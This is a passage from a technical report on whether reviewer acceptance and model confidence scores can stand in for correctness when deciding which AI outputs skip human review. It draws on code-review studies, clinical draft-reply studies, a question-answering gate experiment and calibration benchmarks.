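The earlier one, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be merged as it stood, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. METR estimated that fixing a passing submission would take 26 minutes on average, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers had needed for the whole task. These are rough estimates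 from a very small sample, made by people who did not maintain the projects.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used real maintainers and many more submissions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks. Five models wrote the patches, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, but it did tell them that the patches had passed automated tests and asked them not to mark patches down for lacking new tests.

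The five models each made one attempt at 95 issues, and 265 of the 475 attempts (about 56%) passed the tests. Maintainers would have merged about 21% of the attempts, 34.9 points fewer, which is only around 37% of the patches that passed.

Maintainers are not fully consistent, though. METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. On average they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that the final decision depends partly on taste. METR divided the AI merge rates by 68% to adjust for this inconsistency, which reduced the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainer merge rate to 24.2 points.

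The adjusted gap is a fairer measure of how good the agents are. But the unadjusted rate is relevant to a confidence report about acceptance, because the maintainer who reviews the next patch will be just as inconsistent. That inconsistency also limits how well any score can predict the verdict, since two maintainers may disagree about the same patch.

Part of the gap arises because tests measure correctness imperfectly, not because acceptance differs from correctness. Maintainers rejected some passing patches because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests had missed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests can also be too strict, rejecting valid solutions that differ from the particular change they were written for. To check for this, METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found valid patches for only one of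 27 issues. The clearest cases of correct but unaccepted code are the patches that maintainers rejected for code quality alone, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model it tested dates from September 2025, so the gap may be smaller for current agents.

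### The same checks, a different author

METR hid who wrote the patches, but in ordinary work reviewers often know or suspect that an agent wrote the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 people with code-review experience how likely they would be to accept various changes without asking for more explanation. Every change had passed the project's automated checks. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

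| Type of change | Human-written | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several operations at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

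The gap is widest for restructuring, where passing the checks is weak evidence that nothing else has changed. The gaps near the bottom are small partly because reviewers are unwilling to accept such changes from anyone. For code that runs several operations at once, 49% of respondents still rated the AI version lower than the human one, and only 6% rated it higher.

These answers are about hypothetical changes. The question about AI code also always came second and mentioned additional human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship. If even part of the effect is real, the probability that the same code is accepted depends on whether the reviewer knows that an agent wrote it. If a project starts requiring developers to disclose AI use, a well-calibrated predictor of acceptance could then become miscalibrated without any change in the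 code.

### Rejections that have nothing to do with errors

Watanabe and colleagues tried to establish why projects had turned down 92 of the Claude Code requests. Nobody had given a reason for 59 of them, and the comments on one more were ambiguous. Of the 32 with a recognisable reason, 28 had no identified fault in the code:

- the team solved the problem another way (11);
- the developer had opened the request only to run automated checks and never meant to merge it (5);
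- the request was too large to review (3);
- other changes had made it obsolete (3);
- the contributor or the project had gone quiet (2);
- it conflicted with other changes and was too much work to reconcile (1);
- it offered no clear benefit (1);
- it did not fit the project's direction (1);
- the contributor did not trust AI-generated code enough to go ahead (1).

Two of the other four were poorly designed, one was needlessly complex, and one introduced bugs. Two researchers working independently agreed on only 68.5% of cases, so the classification is somewhat subjective. Even so, a predictor trained to treat every closed request as a failure would mostly learn about project schedules and habits.

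Reviewers also put off looking at requests for reasons unrelated to errors. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 65% said that a vague AI-generated description made them more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written request. Half said the same of very large requests, and a third said it of requests from contributors who had not answered earlier comments. A log that counts every unmerged request as rejected would also count the ones reviewers had postponed or skipped for these reasons.

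An operator could ask reviewers to record a reason for each rejection, then exclude the rejections that don't concern the output. Recording a reason would have to be easy, though, or the extra work could raise the acceptance rate, as in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

### Wrong replies that doctors sent

Doctors who use AI to answer patients' messages see a draft, which they can send, edit or discard. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation of this work by Biro and colleagues (2025). Twenty primary-care doctors reviewed 18 AI-generated drafts, four of which contained significant errors:

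- a misspelled medication name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Seven to nine of the twenty doctors (35% to 45%) sent each of these drafts without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, and only one caught all four. In the survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

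Some doctors edited a wrong draft and left the error in. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the problem with the ketoacidosis reply. Of the 15 who missed it, at most nine sent the reply unedited, so at least six must have changed something else. An acceptance log would record those replies as modified, and the predictor would be trained to treat the edits as objections to the draft, although the doctors had missed the error.

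The study was small and involved no real patients. The paper suggests that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, better agents could make the problem harder to see, because they would make fewer errors but reviewers would approve a larger share of them.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a radiology experiment with a similar result. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested classifications. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions were made up for the experiment and were wrong unusually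 often, so the exact percentages don't apply to hospitals, but the results do show that experience reduces the effect of wrong suggestions without removing it.

### Adequate replies that doctors rewrote

Doctors also change drafts that may have been good enough. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, evaluators often rated AI replies as comparable to or better than clinicians' own in clarity and adequacy of information. But in real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a small simulation in which health professionals found no significant difference in accuracy between ten AI replies and ten written by doctors.

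*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found higher use in a hospital outside the English-speaking world, where clinicians used the draft as a template for 58% of messages. When they kept a substantial part of a draft, about 86% of it appeared in the final message. Most of those drafts were clearly useful, yet a strict acceptance label would count nearly all of them as failures. The drafts didn't save time overall, because clinicians spent longer reading before they acted. *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing*, from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, summarises an analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations, which found that drafts could add editing work.

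These studies used different messages, so they don't show how often doctors rewrite correct drafts. Some of the editing probably reflects personal standards. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, clinicians assessed AI-drafted letters that explain cancer treatment recommendations to patients. Letters with more serious errors got lower ratings, but ratings also varied widely between clinicians, and the paper suggests that clinicians have different thresholds even for drafts of equal technical quality.

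### What an escalated case should show

If seeing a wrong draft makes a doctor more likely to approve it, it may be safer to show no draft when the system has little evidence. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 US clinicians who can prescribe medication what they would want to see when an AI prescribing agent passes them a case.

The clinicians' answers depended on why the agent was unsure. When the case was ambiguous, with several reasonable treatments and no clear favourite in the literature, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted no recommendation. When the agent had seen too few similar cases, 46.9% wanted only the clinical data, without a recommendation, and 36.9% still preferred the options. A clinician can't tell from one overall probability which of these situations applies, because an agent could report 0.5 in both.

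Two-thirds of the clinicians (67.4%) said they would not permit AI prescribing without a calibrated mechanism for handing off cases the agent had low confidence in. LaRocco and colleagues mean calibration to accuracy, not to the chance that a clinician would agree. Most respondents came from one university hospital system. The survey measured preferences, so it doesn't show that either display leads to better prescriptions.

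A clinician who isn't shown the recommendation can't accept it, so the case produces no acceptance label. But if the agent records its recommendation privately, the operator can compare it with the clinician's independent decision. This agreement, when it occurs, is better evidence of correctness than approval of a visible draft.

### Two probabilities from one table

Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 replies to patients, doctors review them all, and a panel of specialists later determines which drafts were correct. The counts below are invented, but the 40% rate at which the doctors approve wrong drafts is in line with the simulation.

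| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent unchanged | 660 | 120 | 780 |
| Changed or discarded | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The probability of acceptance is 780/1,000 = 0.78, and the probability of correctness is 700/1,000 = 0.70. If the agent reports 0.78 for every draft, it is perfectly calibrated to acceptance, with an ECE of zero. Someone who reads 0.78 as the probability of correctness will expect 220 wrong drafts, but there are 300.

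The 660 drafts that were both correct and accepted count towards both probabilities, so the difference depends only on the two kinds of disagreement:

$$\Pr(\text{accepted})-\Pr(\text{correct})=\Pr(\text{accepted and wrong})-\Pr(\text{changed and correct})=0.12-0.04=0.08$$

Acceptance overstates correctness when the wrong outputs reviewers approve outnumber the correct ones they change. In METR's study the imbalance was reversed, with acceptance at about 0.21 and the test pass rate at 0.56. As with the invoices in the opening example, the totals can hide disagreements. If the doctors had changed 120 correct drafts instead of 40, acceptance and correctness would both be 0.70, even though the doctors would have misjudged 240 drafts.

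A more detailed predictor doesn't necessarily help. Suppose half of the drafts reassure the patient and the other half advise a visit, and that doctors approve reassuring replies more readily. The same 1,000 drafts might divide like this:

| Kind of draft | Total | Sent unchanged | Correct | Wrong but sent unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures the patient | 500 | 450 | 350 | 105 |
| Advises a visit | 500 | 330 | 350 | 15 |

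A predictor that has learned this pattern assigns 0.90 to reassuring drafts and 0.66 to the others. It is still perfectly calibrated to acceptance, and it now distinguishes drafts that doctors are more likely to accept from the rest. But both kinds of draft are correct 70% of the time, so the score contains no information about correctness. A threshold of 0.8 would release all 500 reassuring drafts. Of these, 150 would be wrong, while an operator who took 0.90 as the probability that a draft is correct would expect only 50 errors.

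An audit can correct the overall accuracy figure and still give the wrong figure for one kind of draft. The audit formula from the bookkeeping example uses the rates at which reviewers accept correct and wrong outputs, which here are 660/700 = 0.943 and 120/300 = 0.4. It gives the right overall accuracy, (0.78 − 0.4)/(0.943 − 0.4) = 0.70. Applying the same two rates to the reassuring drafts gives (0.90 − 0.4)/(0.943 − 0.4) = 0.92, far above the true 0.70, because doctors approve wrong reassuring drafts much more often than wrong drafts in general. To correct this, the operator would need expert-checked samples of each kind of draft.

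### When acceptance is the right target

Many outputs have no correct answer apart from what the user wants. The tone of an email, the structure of a memo and the names of variables in a program are largely matters of preference. A maintainer who will look after code for years can reasonably reject a version that works but is hard to read. For such outputs, the reviewer's verdict largely determines whether the work is fit for use, so it is a better measure than an automated test.

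Another argument for acceptance doesn't depend on preferences. An operator deciding whether to skip review needs to know what the review would have changed. Doctors would have changed 50 of the 500 reassuring drafts, the 10% that a score of 0.90 implies. If the hospital is content with its current reviews, it loses only those 50 changes by releasing the drafts without review. The argument is sound, but it assumes the reviews are good. In this example, the doctors already let through 105 wrong reassuring drafts, and a hospital that knew this would probably want to improve its reviews before automating them.

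Acceptance is the wrong target when an output can be wrong regardless of the reviewer's opinion, the reviewer could plausibly miss the error, and missing it would do serious harm. A patient with a blood clot is in danger even if the doctor approved the reply. The same applies to a security flaw in a pull request, especially if the person who merges the code also asked the agent to write it. In these cases, the operator needs independent experts to label at least a random sample of outputs.

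Some outputs need both a probability of acceptance and a probability of correctness. For a change to a website's login code, the probability that the maintainer will merge it unchanged helps predict the maintainer's workload, but whether anyone can skip the review should depend on the probability that the change is secure.

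## A question-answering gate: model probabilities, self-ratings and post-hoc calibration

Alves and Vermeersch compared eight confidence scores by using each one to decide which answers could skip human review. They treated each score as a report of how likely an answer was to be correct, so reviewers' habits did not affect the results. Google's Gemma 2, a small language model with two billion parameters, answered 10,705 questions. A program compared each answer with reference answers and counted 81% as correct. SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer is a phrase in a short passage, supplied 98.5% of the questions. The rest came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which the model answered by picking from a list.

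For each score, the researchers looked for a threshold at which 95% of the released answers would be correct, and recorded the share of all answers released at that threshold.

### How the eight scores work

The *token log-probability* score is a model-native probability. If an answer has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th one probability $p_i$, the score is

$$c=\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right),$$

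which is the geometric mean of the probabilities. A plain product would give long answers low scores just for being long.

The choice of which tokens to average over strongly affects AUROC. Gemma wrote each output as a structured record containing a short answer, a one-sentence explanation and the punctuation that formats it. Averaging over the whole record gave an AUROC of 0.64, and averaging over the short answer alone gave 0.80. About four-fifths of the tokens were outside the short answer, and their probabilities depend on things like how many ways the explanation could be worded.

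Suppose one output has two answer tokens with probability 0.95 each and four explanation tokens with probability 0.6 each. Another has two answer tokens at 0.6 and four explanation tokens at 0.9. Both also have four punctuation tokens with a probability of about 1. The geometric mean of the answer-token probabilities is 0.95 for the first output and 0.60 for the second. Over all ten tokens, the means are 0.81 and 0.87, so the output with the less probable answer ranks higher. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *MICE for CATs* with tool calls, where an agent writes a command for another program. They left out the formatting tokens that appear in every call because including them made the confidence estimate noisier.

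Three of the other scores ask a model for a probability:

- For the *self-rating*, the prompt asks Gemma to add a third field to its record, giving the probability that its own answer is correct.
- For the *judging call*, a separate request shows Gemma the passage, the question and the answer. Gemma writes a one-sentence reason and then a probability.
- The *typed-decision model* is a different kind of model, which returns a probability for a yes-or-no question without writing any text. The researchers used an open one called Laya and asked it whether the answer was correct.

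The remaining four are classifiers that the researchers trained on graded answers. One reads Gemma's *hidden state*, the list of 2,304 numbers by which the model represents the text at a given token. They used the last token, because it is the only one whose hidden state can reflect the passage, the question and the whole answer. After putting the numbers on a common scale to get a vector **z**, the classifier computes

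$$c=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}+b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Training sets the 2,304 weights in **w** and the constant *b*, and leaves Gemma unchanged. The other three classifiers use only the text of the passage, the question and the answer. An encoder model turns this text into numbers, from which a logistic regression, a random forest or a set of boosted decision trees predicts whether the answer is correct.

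| Score | AUROC | ECE | Resolution | Answers released at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.064 | 62.1% |
| Text-only random forest | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 22.7% |
| Text-only boosted trees | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 17.8% |
| Token log-probability (answer only) | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.051 | 15.4% |
| Text-only logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.056 | 9.0% |
| Judging call | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.5% |
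| Typed-decision model | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.2% |
| Self-rating | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.0% |

### Why the self-rating released nothing

The three scores with the best ECE released almost no answers, and the self-rating released none even when the target was only 90%. The self-rating took only eight values across all 10,705 answers, and almost every answer had the same one. A threshold has to release or hold back all the answers that share a value. Nearly all of Gemma's answers were in one group that was about 82% correct, and no higher-scoring group was accurate enough to release on its own.

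The self-rating still had a low ECE because Gemma usually gave a number close to its overall accuracy, much like the flat scorer in the invoice example, which gave every entry 0.7. But the self-rating had only about 8% of the maximum possible resolution, compared with about 42% for the hidden-state classifier. Since 81% of answers were correct, that maximum, which a perfect score would reach, is 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.154.

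The hidden-state classifier had a high ECE because its scores were too low. A threshold of only 0.53 was enough to make 95% of the released answers correct. The scores were low partly because correct answers outnumbered wrong ones three to one in training, so the researchers gave each correct answer a third of the weight of a wrong one. If a kind of answer is correct 75% of the time, the correct ones then count for 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25 and the wrong ones also count for 0.25, so the classifier learns to give that kind of answer 0.5. Grading also contributed. Training questions had one reference answer each, while test questions often had several, which made it easier for a test answer to count as correct. When the researchers graded the test answers against a single reference, the reliability error (the squared form of the calibration gap) fell by about half.

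The low scores did not reduce the automation rate, because the researchers chose the threshold using labelled answers. An operator who took the scores at face value and released only answers above 0.95 would have needlessly sent many good answers to review.

Out of 1,000 answers, the hidden-state classifier would release 621, about 31 of them wrong. Reviewers would get the other 379, of which 43% would be wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so they would spend more of their time on answers that need fixing.

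AUROC was a poor guide to how much could be automated at strict accuracy targets. At a 90% target, the token log-probability released 71.8% of answers and the typed-decision model released 57.3%. At 95%, they released only 15.4% and 0.2%. AUROC measures the whole ranking, but the share released at a strict target depends on the highest-ranked answers, and some of those were wrong under both scores. An operator who needs 95% accuracy should measure how many answers a score can release at that target.

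Choosing a threshold and testing it on the same answers can also make a score look better than it is. To check for this, the researchers chose the threshold on nine-tenths of the answers, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this ten times. The hidden-state classifier still released 61.9% of answers. But the text-only logistic regression, with its threshold set for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2% on the held-out answers, an error rate of 5.8% instead of the intended 3%.

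### How far the result carries

The experiment used one small model and, in effect, one dataset. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, the judging call had a slightly higher AUROC than the hidden-state classifier (0.66 against 0.62), but the sample is too small to say which is better. Both datasets are public, so Gemma may have seen some of the answers in training. Alves and Vermeersch work for Egen AI, the consulting company that funded the study, and have not published their code.

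The self-rating and judging-call results are the most doubtful, because both came from the same two-billion-parameter model, and a larger judge might do much better. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* provides some evidence on this. GPT-5.5 judged other models' answers on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, and accepted 84% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Gemma's judging call, with a cut at 0.5, had accepted 94% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a much stronger judge still accepted many wrong answers.

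### Three ways to recalibrate a score

The three common methods of post-hoc calibration all need a calibration set of labelled past outputs. Two of them work on the log-odds of the raw score *c*,

$$\ell=\log\frac{c}{1-c},$$

which is 0 when *c* = 0.5, positive above that and negative below it.

*Platt scaling* stretches and shifts the log-odds:

$$\hat p=\sigma(a\,\ell+b).$$

The operator chooses the values of *a* and *b* that make the labels in the calibration set most probable (maximum likelihood). If the score is already calibrated, the fit gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which leaves the score unchanged.

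*Temperature scaling* has a single parameter:

$$\hat p=\sigma(\ell/T).$$

A temperature *T* above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves scores away from it. Guo and colleagues popularised the method in a 2017 paper, where they found that modern neural networks were often overconfident. Their networks chose between several classes, and they divided all of a network's raw outputs by *T* before converting them to probabilities.

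*Isotonic regression*, which Sinha and Pandey used for the bookkeeping predictor, assumes no particular curve. It groups outputs by raw score and gives each group *k* a new value $m_k$, on the condition that a higher raw score never gets a lower value. With $n_k$ outputs in a group and an observed success rate of $q_k$, it solves

$$\min_{m_1\le m_2\le\dots\le m_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\,(q_k-m_k)^2.$$

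If a group with a higher score did worse than the group below it, the method merges the two and gives both their average.

The table shows all three fitted to 400 invented answers, 100 at each of four raw scores. The raw scores are too low, like those of the hidden-state classifier.

| Raw score | Correct out of 100 | Temperature scaling (*T* = 1.12) | Platt scaling (*a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.93) | Isotonic regression |
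|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 76 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 74 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 96 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Average gap from the observed rate | 0.165 | 0.167 | 0.025 | 0.005 |

Temperature scaling doesn't help here. It divides the log-odds by a constant, and a raw score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so answers with that score stay at 0.5 although 76% of them are correct. The method suits scores that are too far from 0.5 or too close to it on both sides. These scores are too low, and Platt scaling can raise them all through *b*. The researchers' one-third weighting subtracts log 3 ≈ 1.1 from the log-odds, so Platt scaling with *a* = 1 and *b* = log 3 would cancel it exactly.

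Isotonic regression comes closest to the observed rates, but it can fit noise more easily. The difference between 76 and 74 correct answers out of 100 could easily be due to chance. With only a few dozen labels, Platt scaling is usually the safer choice.

### Why recalibration doesn't release more answers

On the real data, Platt scaling reduced the hidden-state classifier's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006. Its AUROC stayed at 0.88 because the mapping keeps the scores in the same order when *a* is positive. In the invented example, a raw threshold of 0.6 and a recalibrated threshold of 0.78 release the same 200 answers, of which 170 are correct. Isotonic regression can lose a little information, because merging two groups removes the order between them.

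After Platt scaling, all eight scores had an ECE of 0.020 or less, so they differed little in calibration. Their Brier scores still ranged from 0.09 for the hidden-state classifier to 0.15 for the self-rating. With a 90% target, a gate using the recalibrated self-rating would still release no answers.

Recalibration is still worthwhile when an operator needs to read the scores as probabilities. Subramani and colleagues used histogram binning to recalibrate the token probabilities of tool calls. They sorted 1,500 labelled calls into 25 bins by raw score and replaced each score with the success rate in its bin. For Llama 3 8B, this cut a smoothed version of ECE from 0.184 to 0.041.

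They also trained classifiers on how closely the text decoded from each of the model's earlier layers matched its final output. These were about as well calibrated as the histogram, at 0.037 and 0.040, but they led to better decisions about which calls to execute when a wrong call carried a heavy penalty. This fits the pattern in the question-answering experiment.

### The same gate on new datasets

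An operator will eventually get questions unlike those in the calibration set. To test this, Alves and Vermeersch applied the scores without retraining to 8,724 questions from six other datasets, including biomedical questions and school reading exams. Gemma got only 65% of these right.

The hidden-state classifier still had the highest AUROC on every new dataset, averaging 0.82, but the share of answers it could release at 95% accuracy fell from 62.1% to 20.7%. The 20.7% figure is a best case, because the researchers chose a new threshold using graded answers from those datasets. None of the other seven scores could release more than 0.4% of answers.

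Keeping an old threshold is riskier. With a cut at 0.5, the accuracy of the released answers fell from 95% to 88%, so their error rate more than doubled. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the classifier released 18% of the wrong answers on the original data and about 16% on the new data. It was still stopping wrong answers about as well as before, and the released answers got worse mainly because more of the new answers were wrong. If 81% of the new answers had been correct, the same cut would have given an accuracy of about 94%.

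The classifier became worse at recognising correct answers. It released 63% of them, down from 76%, and only 21% on a dataset of textbook questions. These errors add review time but don't release wrong answers.

A gate can therefore become less safe because the work has got harder, even if the score distinguishes wrong answers from right ones as well as before. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people keep reviewing a fraction of the high-scoring answers to detect such a change and provide labels for retraining. Random audits like those in the bookkeeping example would serve both purposes.

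### How well calibrated are current models' self-ratings?

Larger models give much better self-ratings than Gemma, but the numbers are still unsafe to take at face value. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that large language models could judge fairly well whether their own answers were right if prompted in a suitable way. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that training with human feedback had made the model's calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* argues that poor calibration persists partly because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. The paper found no calibration figures in the developers' own reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The evidence on current models therefore comes mostly from outside researchers.

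In *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark of questions about changes in satellite images, each model stated a confidence between 0 and 1 with its answer.

| Model | AUROC | Share of runs with confidence of 0.9 or more | Accuracy of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 1.9% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.76 | 41.3% | 96.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.7% | 100% |
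| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 89.1% | 84.9% |

All of these AUROC values are well above the 0.57 of Gemma's self-rating. But a threshold of 0.9 affects the models very differently. It would release almost nothing from the Claude models, although Opus 5.5 got 94.2% of one large group of questions right with an average confidence of 0.71. It would release most of Gemini 3 Flash's answers, but their accuracy would be below the 90% that the threshold seems to imply. An operator who switches models therefore needs to reset the threshold.

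In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), where models had to identify who wrote a text, the Claude models also understated their confidence. Claude Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.4% of its answers, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time.

Claude models can also be overconfident. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* found that all eight models tested were overconfident on the image questions of MMMU-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 had an ECE of 0.108 and overstated its accuracy by ten points on average, while the worst model overstated its accuracy by almost 60 points. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), models rated their confidence before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logic problems, the ECE rose from 0.341 before to 0.472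 after, and the AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. So working through a problem can make a model more confident without making it better at recognizing its errors. Calibration was better on factual recall.

Difficulty is probably the main reason for such differences. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested somewhat older models, found that overconfidence increased as tasks got harder because the models' confidence didn't fall enough. The same pattern appears on very hard tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra predicted that it would resolve 62% of a set of open mathematical conjectures and resolved 10%. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert questions selected because earlier models failed them, the top model answers 54.8% correctly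 and has a root-mean-square calibration error of 39 points. This measure gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. Typical errors were above 80 points when the benchmark came out.

### Good averages that hide a weak signal

Gemma's combination of good calibration and poor discrimination also occurs in much stronger models. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked models to prove research-level results in theoretical computer science and to state how likely an external checker was to accept each proof. Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of about 2%, the lowest in the comparison. But the checker accepted only about 2% of its proofs, and a model can get an error that low by always giving a low probability. According to the paper, the low error doesn't show that the model can identify its rare successes.

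Brier scores also need to be read alongside accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores among the models, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it could have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143 by stating 0.827 for every answer. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, and doing the same would have scored 0.208. The volunteer's confidence ratings therefore improved on a constant guess by about 0.10, and Gemini's by only 0.04. This suggests that the volunteer was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the comparison rests on one person and a small set of questions.

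Some strong models still bunch their ratings together. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had agents answer 41 financial questions from a folder of documents, three times each. GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 98.5, but 82.9% were correct. Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more, and 94.8% of the answers it rated 90 or more were correct, compared with 65% of those it rated 80 to 89. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, the accuracy of Fable 5's 90-or-more group dropped to 88.9%, while its average confidence barely changed. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so the real overconfidence may be smaller.

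Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, seem to give finer-grained ratings. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 91.4% of the ratings from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models still concentrate their ratings on too few values, which limits how much further training can improve them. First training the model to use a wider range of ratings improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

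On some tasks, a model's self-rating barely predicts whether an individual answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to guess an author's age group from their writing. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Stated confidence was a better predictor of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

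For a gate, calibration errors matter most at the top of the confidence scale. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports these errors separately from the average. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 had similar average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13, but their errors at the highest confidence level were 0.008, 0.05 and 0.12, respectively.

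### Which scores an operator can get

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can use any of the eight scores, including the hidden-state classifier. With a commercial model, the options depend on what the provider makes available. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that commercial providers often restrict access to token probabilities, but they don't list which ones still offer it. Access can also differ between models from the same provider, so an operator should check the documentation for the exact model before designing a gate around them.

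An operator without access to the model's internals can still use self-ratings, a judging call or a text-only classifier. In the experiment with Gemma, text-only classifiers matched the AUROC of the token log-probability. But they need thousands of graded answers, and on new datasets they released almost no answers when the released answers had to be 95% accurate. A self-rating needs no training data, but the operator still has to label enough answers to find out how often the ones that model rates 0.9 are correct on that task.

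## Certifying an agent by repeated sampling

An operator who can't see a commercial model's token probabilities can still ask it the same question several times. If eight of ten answers agree, the operator uses the majority answer and reports a confidence of 0.8. This is the simplest consistency check. It works only if the model's output has some randomness, and it needs a rule for which answers match, because "$1,200" and "1200 dollars" should count as one answer.

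For free text, *semantic entropy* groups answers by meaning, with two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If group *g* contains a share $p_g$ of the answers, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_g p_g\log p_g.$$

The entropy of the answers is zero when they all agree and rises as they scatter. An 8–2 split gives 0.50 and an 8–1–1 split gives 0.64, although the largest group has 80% of the answers in both.

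In one of the comparisons in the opening section, agreement between samples had more than twice the resolution of self-ratings. But an operator still needs labelled outputs to convert agreement into a probability that the answer is right.

### Why eight out of ten is not 0.8

The share of matching answers estimates how often the model would give that answer again. Suppose a company pays for a year of web hosting in advance, and its rules put such payments under "prepaid expenses". An agent that doesn't know the rule files the invoice under "software subscriptions" every time. Ten attempts give the same wrong answer, so agreement is 1.0 but the probability of being correct is zero.

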